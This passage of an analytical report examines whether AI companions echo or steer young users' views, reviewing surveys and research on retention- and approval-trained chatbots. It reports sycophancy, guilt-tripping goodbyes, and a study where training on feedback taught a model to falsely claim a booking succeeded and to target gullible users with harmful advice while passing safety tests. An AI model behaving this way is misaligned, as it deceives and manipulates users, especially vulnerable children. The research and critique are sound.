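# AI companions and young people's values: echoing the user's views or steering them

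## What echoing and steering mean, and how to tell them apart

An AI companion is a chatbot or talking toy built for continuing emotional interaction, such as friendship, comfort or romance. The user picks or designs a character and talks to it by text or voice, often over months. In the United States the best-known apps are Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* adds xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its own companions in 2025. China has many small sellers. For *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”*, a China Youth Daily investigation, 邹 and 刘 (2026) searched an app store for "AI companionship" and found more than a hundred apps. Some had a dozen or so downloads and others several hundred thousand, and their age labels ranged from 4 to 18. Chinese manufacturers also put chatbots into toys and children's smartwatches.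 China's new rules on companion services, in force since July 2026, are based on a similar idea, "sustained emotional interaction", as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) translates it.

Sellers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, all of which depend on retention, the share of users who return after a given time. Some companions crudely pressure users to stay. Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways* describes user tests in which a companion told a user who wanted to stop, "No. You can't. I won't allow you to leave me". Being pleasant is a gentler and probably more common method. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people grow attached to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and "unfailingly compliant".

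People commonly expect that if AI companions sell by being agreeable, they will echo children's values rather than teach them anyone else's. It matters whether this is true, because a company's owner or a government might want companions to steer children toward other values.

### How many minors use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on what a survey counts. The most quoted figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families. Of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Thirteen percent used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

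The 72% figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of how many teenagers have used companion apps. The researchers described companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes, and they included ChatGPT and Claude where teenagers used them that way. Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with general chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, and only 64% had used an AI chatbot of any kind, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Companion users cannot outnumber chatbot users, so the two surveys must differ in sample or, more likely, in how respondents understood the question.

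Newer surveys are more helpful because they cover what young people do with AI rather than which products they use. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it at least once, and 13% did so at least weekly (about 11% of all the children surveyed). Only 5% of all the children would take their feelings to a chatbot before a person, but this rose to 16% among those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* found that 12% of teenagers have had emotional support from a chatbot.

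Surveys with broader questions produce higher figures. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 US pupils aged 9 to 17. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds use chatbots for schoolwork and also use them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That would include a 15-year-old in the same article who kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would survive. The latest American census, from October 2026, counts chatbots and companions together, and 36% of nine-year-olds have used at least one of them, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Gallup asked about companionship separately, and 33% of its respondents had used AI for it. But they were aged 15 to 22 and lived in 16 countries, according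 to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), so many were adults and most may not have been American.

For China, the main source is a survey of 8,563 school pupils in seven provinces and cities, carried out by the China Youth and Children Research Center between June and August 2025. 人民日报's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026), a People's Daily article, reports that 61.7% had used AI, 35.2% chatted with it or told it private thoughts, and 21.5% agreed that they only wanted to talk with AI and not with real people. The 35.2% must be a share of AI users, not of all respondents as Zou (2026) presents it in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*, because the same list has 71% using AI for homework, more than had used AI at all. The share of all pupils who chat or confide is therefore nearer 22%. Among the AI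 users, 46.4% said they would turn to AI rather than to people around them when troubled, well above the 35.2% who reported chatting or confiding, so some may have been stating a preference rather than a habit.

Primary pupils were more likely than older pupils to use AI for chatting and for talking over worries, according to AFPBB News' *小中高生の6割以上にAIの利用経験 中国でアンケート調査*. In a larger and newer Chinese survey, with 49,000 questionnaires, 23.1% of the minors online worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI, according to 李 and 宿 (2026) in China Youth Daily's *青少年发展蓝皮书揭示未成年人用网新特征*. That survey does not measure companion use.

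So a sizeable minority of children in both countries tell an AI system about their feelings, and many of them use a general assistant rather than a companion app. None of these surveys covered whether the children's opinions changed.

### Mood, self-image, opinion

Mirroring means reflecting a user's own mood, self-image or opinions back to them. A companion can do one of these without the others. If a girl has quarrelled with a friend, it may reply in her own sad tone (mood), tell her she is a loyal person whom others fail to appreciate (self-image), or agree that the friend's politics are stupid (opinion). Values count as opinions here, so evidence that companions comfort or flatter users is little help in judging whether they pass on values.

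Most complaints from parents and teachers concern self-image. 人民日报 reports that the head of a rural teaching post in Qinghai asked a visiting researcher whether somebody could get the AI to stop saying only nice things. In the same article, Sun Hongyan, who led the pupil survey, says that children form an identity from the attitudes of people around them, as if looking in a mirror, and that they need a true one. In her terms, a flattering companion is a bad mirror. Its flattery still counts as echoing here, because it draws on the child's own hopeful picture of herself.

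Researchers use the term sycophancy for excessive agreement with the user or flattery of them, and research on chatbots often describes two kinds. Agreement sycophancy is over-affirming what the user does or is. In an example from 邹 and 刘, a mother in Wuhan posed as her nine-year-old, who wanted concert tickets, and asked an AI what to do if the mother refused to give the money. The AI suggested finding other pretexts and asking for small sums several times. Perspective sycophancy is more subtle. It means framing an answer from the user's own viewpoint, with or without openly endorsing it. For example, a pupil who dislikes a phone ban might ask what phone bans do and get an answer made up of the reasons pupils dislike them. This may have much the same effect as telling the pupil "you are right". Researchers have measured both kinds in logs of real conversations.

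Amplification goes further than mirroring. It can mean that the AI reflects a view back in a stronger form, or that it leaves the user more extreme or more certain than before. These are different findings, and they are easy to confuse. The same China Youth Daily investigation describes a lonely 16-year-old in Sichuan who asked a little-known companion app how to survive alone, apart from society. The app told him to explore such a life actively, for instance by camping by himself deep in the mountains. The reply was stronger than the question because the boy had asked how to live that way and the app also encouraged him to do it. The article does not establish whether he then wanted to leave society more than before, which would require measuring his views before and after the exchange.

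Value steering means moving users with different starting views towards a position that someone other than the user has chosen. People often group it with amplification. The Live Science article, for example, warns that companions create "echo chambers" and cites Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab that denies climate change and the efficacy of vaccines. Arya echoes a user who already thinks climate change is a hoax, but if the same replies persuade a user who accepts the science, Gab has steered her towards the position it chose.

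A chatbot's reward model, system prompt and default answers largely determine whether it echoes a user's views or steers them. A reward model is trained to score replies, and developers use its scores to choose among candidate replies or to train the chatbot. If the scores track what users like, they will tend to favour agreement. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, which are usually hidden from the user and which the operator can change in an afternoon. The default answer is what a model says when it knows nothing of the user's view. Defaults matter especially with children. A ten-year-old who asks what a war was about may have no opinion for the companion to echo, and so will get only the default answer. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, says in the People's Daily article that minors are still forming their values and that companies offering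 these models have to take seriously how AI talks to them.

### Apart or together

The Arya case suggests a test. Researchers could have users who start on opposite sides of a question talk to the same companion, then measure their views again. If the companion amplifies users' views, the two groups move further apart. If it steers them, both move towards the same position, and if it only echoes them, their views stay where they were.

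Some invented numbers show how this works. They are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let views on some question run from -5 to +5, and let each step of conversation move the user a tenth of the way towards what the companion says:

new view = old view + 0.1 × (companion's position − old view)

One user starts at +2 and another at -2. Suppose the companion voices 1.5 times whatever the user thinks. The first user hears +3 and moves a tenth of the way there, to +2.1. The companion then voices +3.15, and the user's view keeps growing by 5% a step. After ten steps the two users stand at about +3.3 and -3.3. Suppose instead that the companion argues for +3 with everybody. Each user's distance from +3 then shrinks by a tenth at every step, and after ten steps they stand at about +2.7 and +1.3.

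| What the companion voices | User who began at +2 | User who began at -2 | Distance between them (4 at the start) | Average (0 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own view | +2.00 | -2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 times the user's view | +3.26 | -3.26 | 6.52 | 0 |
| Always +3 | +2.65 | +1.26 | 1.39 | +1.95 |
| The user's view plus one point | +3.00 | -1.00 | 4.00 | +1.00 |

The user who began at +2 shows why pairs are necessary. She rises under both amplification (to 3.3) and steering (to 2.7), so a researcher who had only her conversations could not tell which had happened. A user with no view at all also helps to distinguish the two. Someone who starts at zero stays there with the amplifying companion, because 1.5 times zero is zero, but moves to about +1.95 with the companion that argues for +3. On this arithmetic, an echoing companion would not move a child who has not made up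 her mind in either direction.

In the last row of the table, the companion stays close to each user's view but always leans one point in the same direction. Both users would find it agreeable. Their views each shift a full point the same way, so the distance between them never changes, and a researcher who measured only that distance would report plain echoing. The test therefore needs the average as well as the distance. If people from both sides drift in one direction, somebody or something is steering them, even if their views get no closer together.

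The test also doesn't show anyone's intentions. A companion that always argues for the moderate position, at zero, would bring the two users to +0.7 and -0.7, which is also movement towards one point. Determining whether a person chose that point or it came from the training data requires other evidence, such as a leaked system prompt or a regulator's instructions.

The model also leaves out much about people, and the biggest omission is probably distrust. The user at -2 who hears +3 may dismiss it because it is five points from her own view. If she ignores it completely while the user who started closer to +3 moves as before, the two end up 4.65 points apart, and a failed attempt at steering looks like amplification (although the average, at about +0.3, still shows the steering). She may also get bored or annoyed and delete the app. The people who remain will then be those who agreed from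 the start, and a survey of them would show users agreeing with their companion although it had persuaded nobody. Steering is therefore also a commercial risk, because the seller may lose the customers whose views are furthest from the companion's.

Parents, teachers, friends and video feeds also change a child's views over the months in which a companion might. People who give an extreme answer one week tend to give a milder one the next, even if nothing has influenced them, and this can be mistaken for convergence. A sound experiment therefore needs a comparison group that talks to no companion, or talks to one about something else. A single scale of opinion also doesn't measure certainty. Two users who start and finish at +2 and -2 but no longer doubt their views would count as unmoved in the table, even though the companion has amplified both users' views by the definition above.

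## Training on retention and approval: Chai's companions and OpenAI's GPT-4o

People who expect companions to echo children's views usually argue that companies train chatbots on whatever brings users back, and that agreement brings users back. Companies have documented quite well that they train chatbots this way, but the claim that agreement brings users back is mostly inference.

Chai Research, which makes the companion app CHAI, trained its chatbots on signs that users would stay and return. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in its general assistant ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated version within days because it flattered people. Neither company's account separates minors from adults.

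### Chai's reward model

Retention is hard to train on directly. To learn whether a reply brings a user back after thirty days, a company has to wait thirty days, and by then the user may have read hundreds of other replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for signs within a conversation that could stand in for retention.

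One sign was whether the user kept writing. When a user left a conversation, the researchers labelled the last reply, or in later versions the last two, as 0 and all the earlier ones as 1. This is crude, since users may leave for reasons unrelated to the reply, but such cases should largely average out over millions of conversations. Another sign was whether the user pressed the retry button, which rejects a reply and requests a different one. Rejected replies got 0 and all others got 1. Chai also asked users to rate about 5% of replies with one to four stars.

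The researchers had 50 million stretches of conversation from the app, each ending in a chatbot reply. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to read the end of a conversation (in most versions the last 256 tokens, a little under 200 words) and estimate the chance that the reply deserved a 1:

score = probability that the user keeps writing, given this reply and the conversation so far

The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. When a user sent a message, GPT-J generated four candidate replies, and the reward model scored them without changing GPT-J. The user saw only the reply with the highest score.

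In a made-up example, a boy writes that his sister called him selfish. The four candidate replies might say that she is wrong, say that she may have a point, ask what happened, or add a sudden twist to the story he and the character have been telling. The reward model picks the reply most similar to those after which earlier users kept chatting. That may often be the one that takes his side, but the labels don't record whether a reply agreed with the user, so the question or the plot twist might score just as well.

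To find out whether the method worked, the researchers ran A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one. The first test usually lasted twelve hours and compared the average length of conversations. If a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a second test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded for thirty days who came back. One of these longer tests compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

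| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Use of the retry button | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | -8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | -7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | -8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative gains, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 10 of every 100 new users had previously been active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13. The gain grew over the month, which the researchers took to mean that the reward model slowed the rate at which users stopped returning.

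The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The model trained to predict that users would not press retry barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in day-30 users was about twice that of the model trained to predict that users would keep writing. Fewer rejected replies can't explain the difference, because the retry model reduced them slightly less than the other model did. Perhaps some replies keep people typing without making them want to return. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that conversation length and retention shouldn't be treated as a single measure of "engagement".

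The amount of training data affected conversation length more than the size of the reward model did. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about 5. A popular app therefore has an advantage over a small one, because its users supply the data as they chat.

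Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen replies agreed with users more often, and they did not ask users about their opinions before or after. The 30% gain in retention could have come from more agreement, or from livelier stories and fewer blunders.

Fewer blunders are probably part of the explanation, since a chatbot of that size easily loses track of the conversation or forgets its character. The star ratings support this. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5), which may be no real effect, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies helped more than favoring the ones users liked best. If agreement kept people talking, one would expect training on four-star ratings, the most explicit sign of approval, to have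 worked better.

The paper has two smaller weaknesses. The researchers excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the average length because a few very long ones made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations ran past 500 messages, and those users are presumably the ones a parent would worry about most. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with the letter X in a couple of places where a number should be.

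### Chai and Ash since 2023

Chai put the system into its app in March 2023, according to the timeline on its website, which credits the system with a "huge boost" in day-30 retention. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), the company's researchers again judged chatbots by retention and engagement. Chai's *Applied Research* page connects better AI with increases in "monetization and engagement". In a 2025 press release on the website of WFMJ, an American television station, Chai says that it has since trained the chatbot itself on users' preferences, and that this also increases day-30 retention. Preference training changes what the chatbot writes, whereas the 2023 reward model could only choose among replies that GPT-J would have written without it.

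The makers of a mental-health chatbot called Ash have taken more care over agreement. *SAGE* (2026) describes how they improve its system prompt. They keep one prompt in use, test up to three clinically reviewed alternatives against it at a time, and compare them mainly by how many users return the next day. But they first exclude any alternative that does worse on offline checks for safety or sycophancy. They defend retention partly on grounds of convenience, since an app logs it automatically while many users skip questionnaires, and partly because Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. (That is a correlation. People who are getting better may simply find it easier to keep using an app.)

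Ash's developers included the check evidently because they thought that selecting for return visits might make the model more sycophantic. The check also shows that a company can pursue retention while limiting how much its product agrees with users. A Chinese seller that has to comply with the country's new ban on excessive catering to users could do something similar.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used a more direct sign of approval. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By fuelling users' anger, the model amplified their feelings rather than mirroring them.

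OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The model writes replies to a prompt, the signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

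Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 6 on the primary signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 5.9 to 4.5. If approval counts for more than a third, the flattering reply scores higher. Developers can therefore train a model to flatter people without intending to, by giving users' approval slightly too much weight.

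OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it:

- The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

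OpenAI had to choose between the test results and its testers' unease, and it relied on the results. The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they measured user approval, which the model had also been trained on. They compared models by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a flattering model would pass if users liked flattery.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly fixed much of it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A company can thus make a chatbot noticeably less agreeable overnight by changing the system prompt, without retraining, and could presumably make it more agreeable the same way.

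The episode is fairly good evidence that training a model on users' approval can make it agree with them more, though people often overstate that evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, and its posts don't compare the update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift.

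The GPT‑4o update is much weaker as evidence about retention. Most users had it for three or four days, too short a time to learn whether flattered people are still around a month later. OpenAI's own diagnosis also points away from retention. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If that is right, developers who train for longer-term results should get less flattery. That is a reasonable hope, but the post offers no data for it.

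### Approval without agreement

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o affair describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. This definition covers more than agreeing with users, and two experiments at Meta show why the difference between seeking approval and agreeing matters.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant on "love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to only about one reply in a thousand. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of love reactions rose by 9.7% in a live test. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

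The trained assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began saying goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

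Chai's main label would have penalised this behaviour, because a reply that ends the conversation gets a 0. So hearts and further messages, both reasonable proxies for user satisfaction, reward opposite things at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues did find that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But contented users probably both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

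That study did not measure whether chatbots agreed with users' opinions. Its closest evidence concerns refusals. The reward model tended to give lower scores to replies that refused a request, even when refusing was right, because users seldom reward a refusal. A chatbot trained only on such scores would become more compliant. Parents may dislike both compliance and agreement, but doing what a child asks is different from endorsing what the child believes.

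Meta's other experiment is closer to companion apps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In seven-day tests, the team measured how many people engaged with the characters and how much they engaged. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

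Over the fifteen versions, the characters' replies became more cooperative, more positive (from about 45% of replies to 60%) and less preachy (from about 25% to under 18%). This roughly fits the common expectation, since a character that lectures less will probably contradict its user less. But the researchers did not measure agreement, and they had deliberately worked on some of these traits. For example, they regularly had annotators mark needless refusals, so a fall in refusals may come from that rather than from the pursuit of engagement.

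Nie and colleagues also tried predicting users' thumbs-up clicks. They found that people tend to click at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, and they concluded that rewarding such clicks would reproduce ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. They did not train directly on the predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

One of their failures suggests a limit on flattery. In the twelfth version, they trained the model too hard towards high scores from their reward model. On samples of user conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, but users did not spend more time engaging: the second engagement measure fell by 2.9%. The new version also used more emoji. A company that checks its reward model against users' behaviour will notice when they tire of something. Users apparently tired of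 emoji and may also tire of constant praise, though nobody has published that test for praise.

### Rewarding a change in the user

In the cases so far, training rewarded chatbots for adapting to users. It can also reward them for changing users, or for exploiting the few who are easiest to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users so they could run experiments that would be unethical on people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. They then retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

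On political questions, the model inferred the simulated user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. It had agreed often before the training and agreed more often afterwards. Of these experiments, this one shows most directly that training on approval increases agreement with users' opinions. But the result is somewhat circular, because the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward agreement.

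In another situation, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and they gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The same kind of reward thus produced both echoing users and steering them away from what they had asked for.

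Williams and colleagues then tested what happens when most users reward good advice and only a few reward bad advice. In simulated therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers gave the susceptible users backgrounds that suggested gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, and gave the other users backgrounds that suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from these cues and encourage the harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else.

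This kind of behavior is hard to see in averages. If a companion gave terrible advice to all of the susceptible 2% and to nobody else, a reviewer who sampled 100 conversations would find, on average, two bad ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests, and sometimes scored better. Adding safety training during the process did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on safety tests. Filtering the training conversations with another language model helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

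It is uncertain whether this carries over to children. The simulated users came with written descriptions of their weaknesses, which real users do not supply. But a child who talks to a companion every night for months tells it a great deal, and a ten-year-old may be easier to convince than most adults. The researchers acknowledged that their least realistic setting was the one with users who were undecided about a harmful action. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would go ahead.

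*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the more general problem that last case illustrates. If an AI system can influence what people want, training it to satisfy them can reward it for changing their wants into ones that are easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues cite the paper for the point that people's emotions, beliefs and preferences are malleable, and that a system trained on human feedback may exploit this.

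Training that rewards only the next reply favours going along with what users already want, while training that rewards the total over months can favour changing what they want. Suppose a companion can please a girl at a level of 6 each week by talking about football, which she already likes. It could instead spend two weeks drawing her into a fantasy world that it is better at, which she enjoys at only 4 during those weeks, and then please her at 8 each week for as long as she stays. If the developer rewards only the next reply, the companion sticks to football, because 6 beats 4. If the developer rewards the total over ten weeks, football scores 60 and the fantasy world scores 72. The numbers are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend much on them.

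This makes OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction seem less reassuring. The same concern applies to Chai, though weakly. Chai's 2023 reward model looked only one or two messages ahead, so it did little to reward replies that would change a user slowly. But the company also compared whole systems by how many users were active after thirty days, which favours a system that has changed its users if those users stay longer.

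Such a change would look like value steering in a before-and-after test. If children with very different interests all came to prefer a companion's company to other people's, they would drift in the same direction, as steered users would. But nobody would have chosen that preference for them, except in the sense that the seller chose to train for retention and the training produced that preference. There is also no obvious reason why training for retention would favour one party or one account of history, unless people who hold that view also chat more.

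### Guilt at the goodbye

Companions can also keep users by making it unpleasant to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. Longer conversations contained one more often, in some cases over half the time, so users who say goodbye tend to be the most engaged.

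The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and said goodbye. The companions responded to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with some form of emotional manipulation. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others mentioned a selfie they had just taken and asked whether the user wanted to see it. Others wrote as though they were physically holding the user back.

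In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed because they were curious, or because the pressure angered them and they wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

The behaviour is close to the opposite of agreement, since the user says she wants to leave and the companion argues with her. Yet under Chai's label for continued writing, the guilt-inducing reply would count as a success because she sent another message. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish how the apps came to do this. A developer could have written it into a system prompt, training on engagement could have produced it, or the underlying model could have learned it from romantic fiction.

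In the last experiment, people who met these tactics felt more manipulated, were more inclined to abandon the app, and were more likely to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages drew the worst reactions. A tactic that prolongs a conversation may therefore make the user less likely to return. This would fit Chai's odd result, in which the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the weakest at bringing people back, although no one has shown that guilt had anything to do with it. It also means that a company rewarding only long sessions has more reason to tolerate guilt than one rewarding day-30 retention. The experiments included no children, so it is unclear whether a lonely twelve-year-old would delete an annoying app as readily as an adult might.

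### Engagement and obedience

Meta's characters suggest that a seller can train a companion to keep users coming back and still make it argue for a position, though the two aims may conflict to some degree. Each character has a written description of its personality and instructions, and Nie and colleagues had testers mildly challenge the characters to see whether they stuck to it. The share of replies that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, before and around the public launch, while the team was also making the characters more engaging. The researchers concluded that following instructions and being engaging need not conflict.

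A character that follows its instructions well will follow them no matter who wrote them. On Meta's platforms, ordinary users write most of the instructions, which concern things like tone and personality. Users can enjoy talking to a grumpy pirate who stays grumpy, even though he contradicts everybody. The researchers did not test an instruction to defend a political position against users who reject it, which might drive away many more users.

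Users notice when a company changes a companion they are attached to. De Freitas and colleagues recall that when Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief. A company that abruptly added a political slant to an existing companion would risk a similar response. The risk would be lower if the change were gradual or if the companion had the slant from the start.

A company could run a simple test of the link between agreement and retention by releasing two versions of a companion that differ only in how readily they agree, then counting how many people still use each after thirty days. Chai had the users and the testing system to do this in 2023. To study values as well, the company would have to ask users their opinions at the start and end, and it would need parents' consent for children.

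## What companion chat logs and memory tests show

Even if training on approval makes chatbots more agreeable, they may match users' moods without echoing their opinions. Studies of companion apps have mostly recorded emotions and safety failures. The better measurements of agreement with users' opinions come from tests of general-purpose assistants that were given a record of an adult user's earlier chats.

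### Screenshots from Reddit

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed over 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users of companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An AI model extracted the text from the images and identified who had written each message. Three people checked a sample of its output and found about 90% of it correct.

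To score emotions, the researchers used a classifier trained on Reddit comments. It reads a message and gives each emotion a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the message expresses that emotion. The researchers looked at joy, love, optimism, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They then estimated how closely each reply followed the message before it:

change in the reply's score = slope × change in the user's score

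Replies exaggerate changes in the user's mood only if the slope is above 1. A slope of 1 means they match every change, and a slope of 0 means they don't vary with the user's mood.

All the slopes were positive. They were highest for joy (0.333) and love (0.308), and much lower for sadness (0.166) and anger (0.113). If a user's joy score rises by 0.6 from one message to another, the reply's joy score rises by about 0.2. For anger, the same increase corresponds to a rise of only about 0.07. The paper gives the full range of slopes as 0.089 to 0.333, but its table lists 0.068 for surprise.

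This is good evidence that companions follow users' moods. In a separate test, the emotional ups and downs of a user's messages resembled those of the companion's replies in the same conversation more than those of replies in a randomly chosen conversation.

The slopes that Chu and colleagues report don't support their further conclusion that chatbots "amplify affective signals". The slope for anger is 0.113, which means that when the user's anger changes, the anger in the reply changes by only about 11% as much. The true slopes are probably higher, because the classifier makes mistakes on short messages and these errors flatten the slopes. But the slope for anger would have to be about nine times as high to exceed 1, the level above which replies would amplify the user's anger.

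The claim of amplification seems to rest on another test, of how chatbots reply to a "spike", the first message in which a user's score for some emotion passes 0.5. Replies to spikes scored higher than the chatbots' own average for that emotion. For example, if a chatbot's replies average 0.03 for anger and a user's message jumps to 0.7, a reply that scores 0.12 is four times the chatbot's average but still far below the user's score. The scores are also a poor measure of how strong an emotion is, because 0.9 for anger means that the classifier is nearly sure the message is angry, not that the message is very angry.

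The chatbots also tended to be slightly more cheerful than the users they were talking to, so they did not mirror users' moods exactly. They scored lower on anger and disgust, and higher on joy and optimism.

A companion can also match a user's mood while openly disagreeing with them. In one example from the paper, a user swears at a companion, which screams back in rage and demands to know what the user's problem is. In another, a user says it is funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot totally agrees. The chatbot is echoing the user's opinion, but the researchers present the exchange as an example of hateful content. They did not count how often companions agreed with users' beliefs.

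The sample has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Users chose what to post, and people tend to post what is funny or shocking. The median conversation had five turns, far too few to show whether a companion changes over months. Members of the companion forums seemed younger than members of forums about human relationships, judging by the other forums they used, but nobody knows how many of the posters were minors.

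Amplification is easier to find when it involves the user's self-image. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in the real conversations it examined ascribed grand significance to the user. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might bar it from sentience, the chatbot made the idea sound more important than the user had, calling it "a huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. But the study focused on delusional spirals, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower.

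### Replika and nine invented users

Researchers who study posted screenshots can't control what users say. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) instead had a language model chat with Replika as nine invented people. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

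Each persona first had 40 introductory exchanges with Replika, because companion apps often behave differently once they have some history with a user. The persona then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns, such as planning to skip meals or deciding whether to stop taking medication. GPT-5 labelled the 1,674 replies by type.

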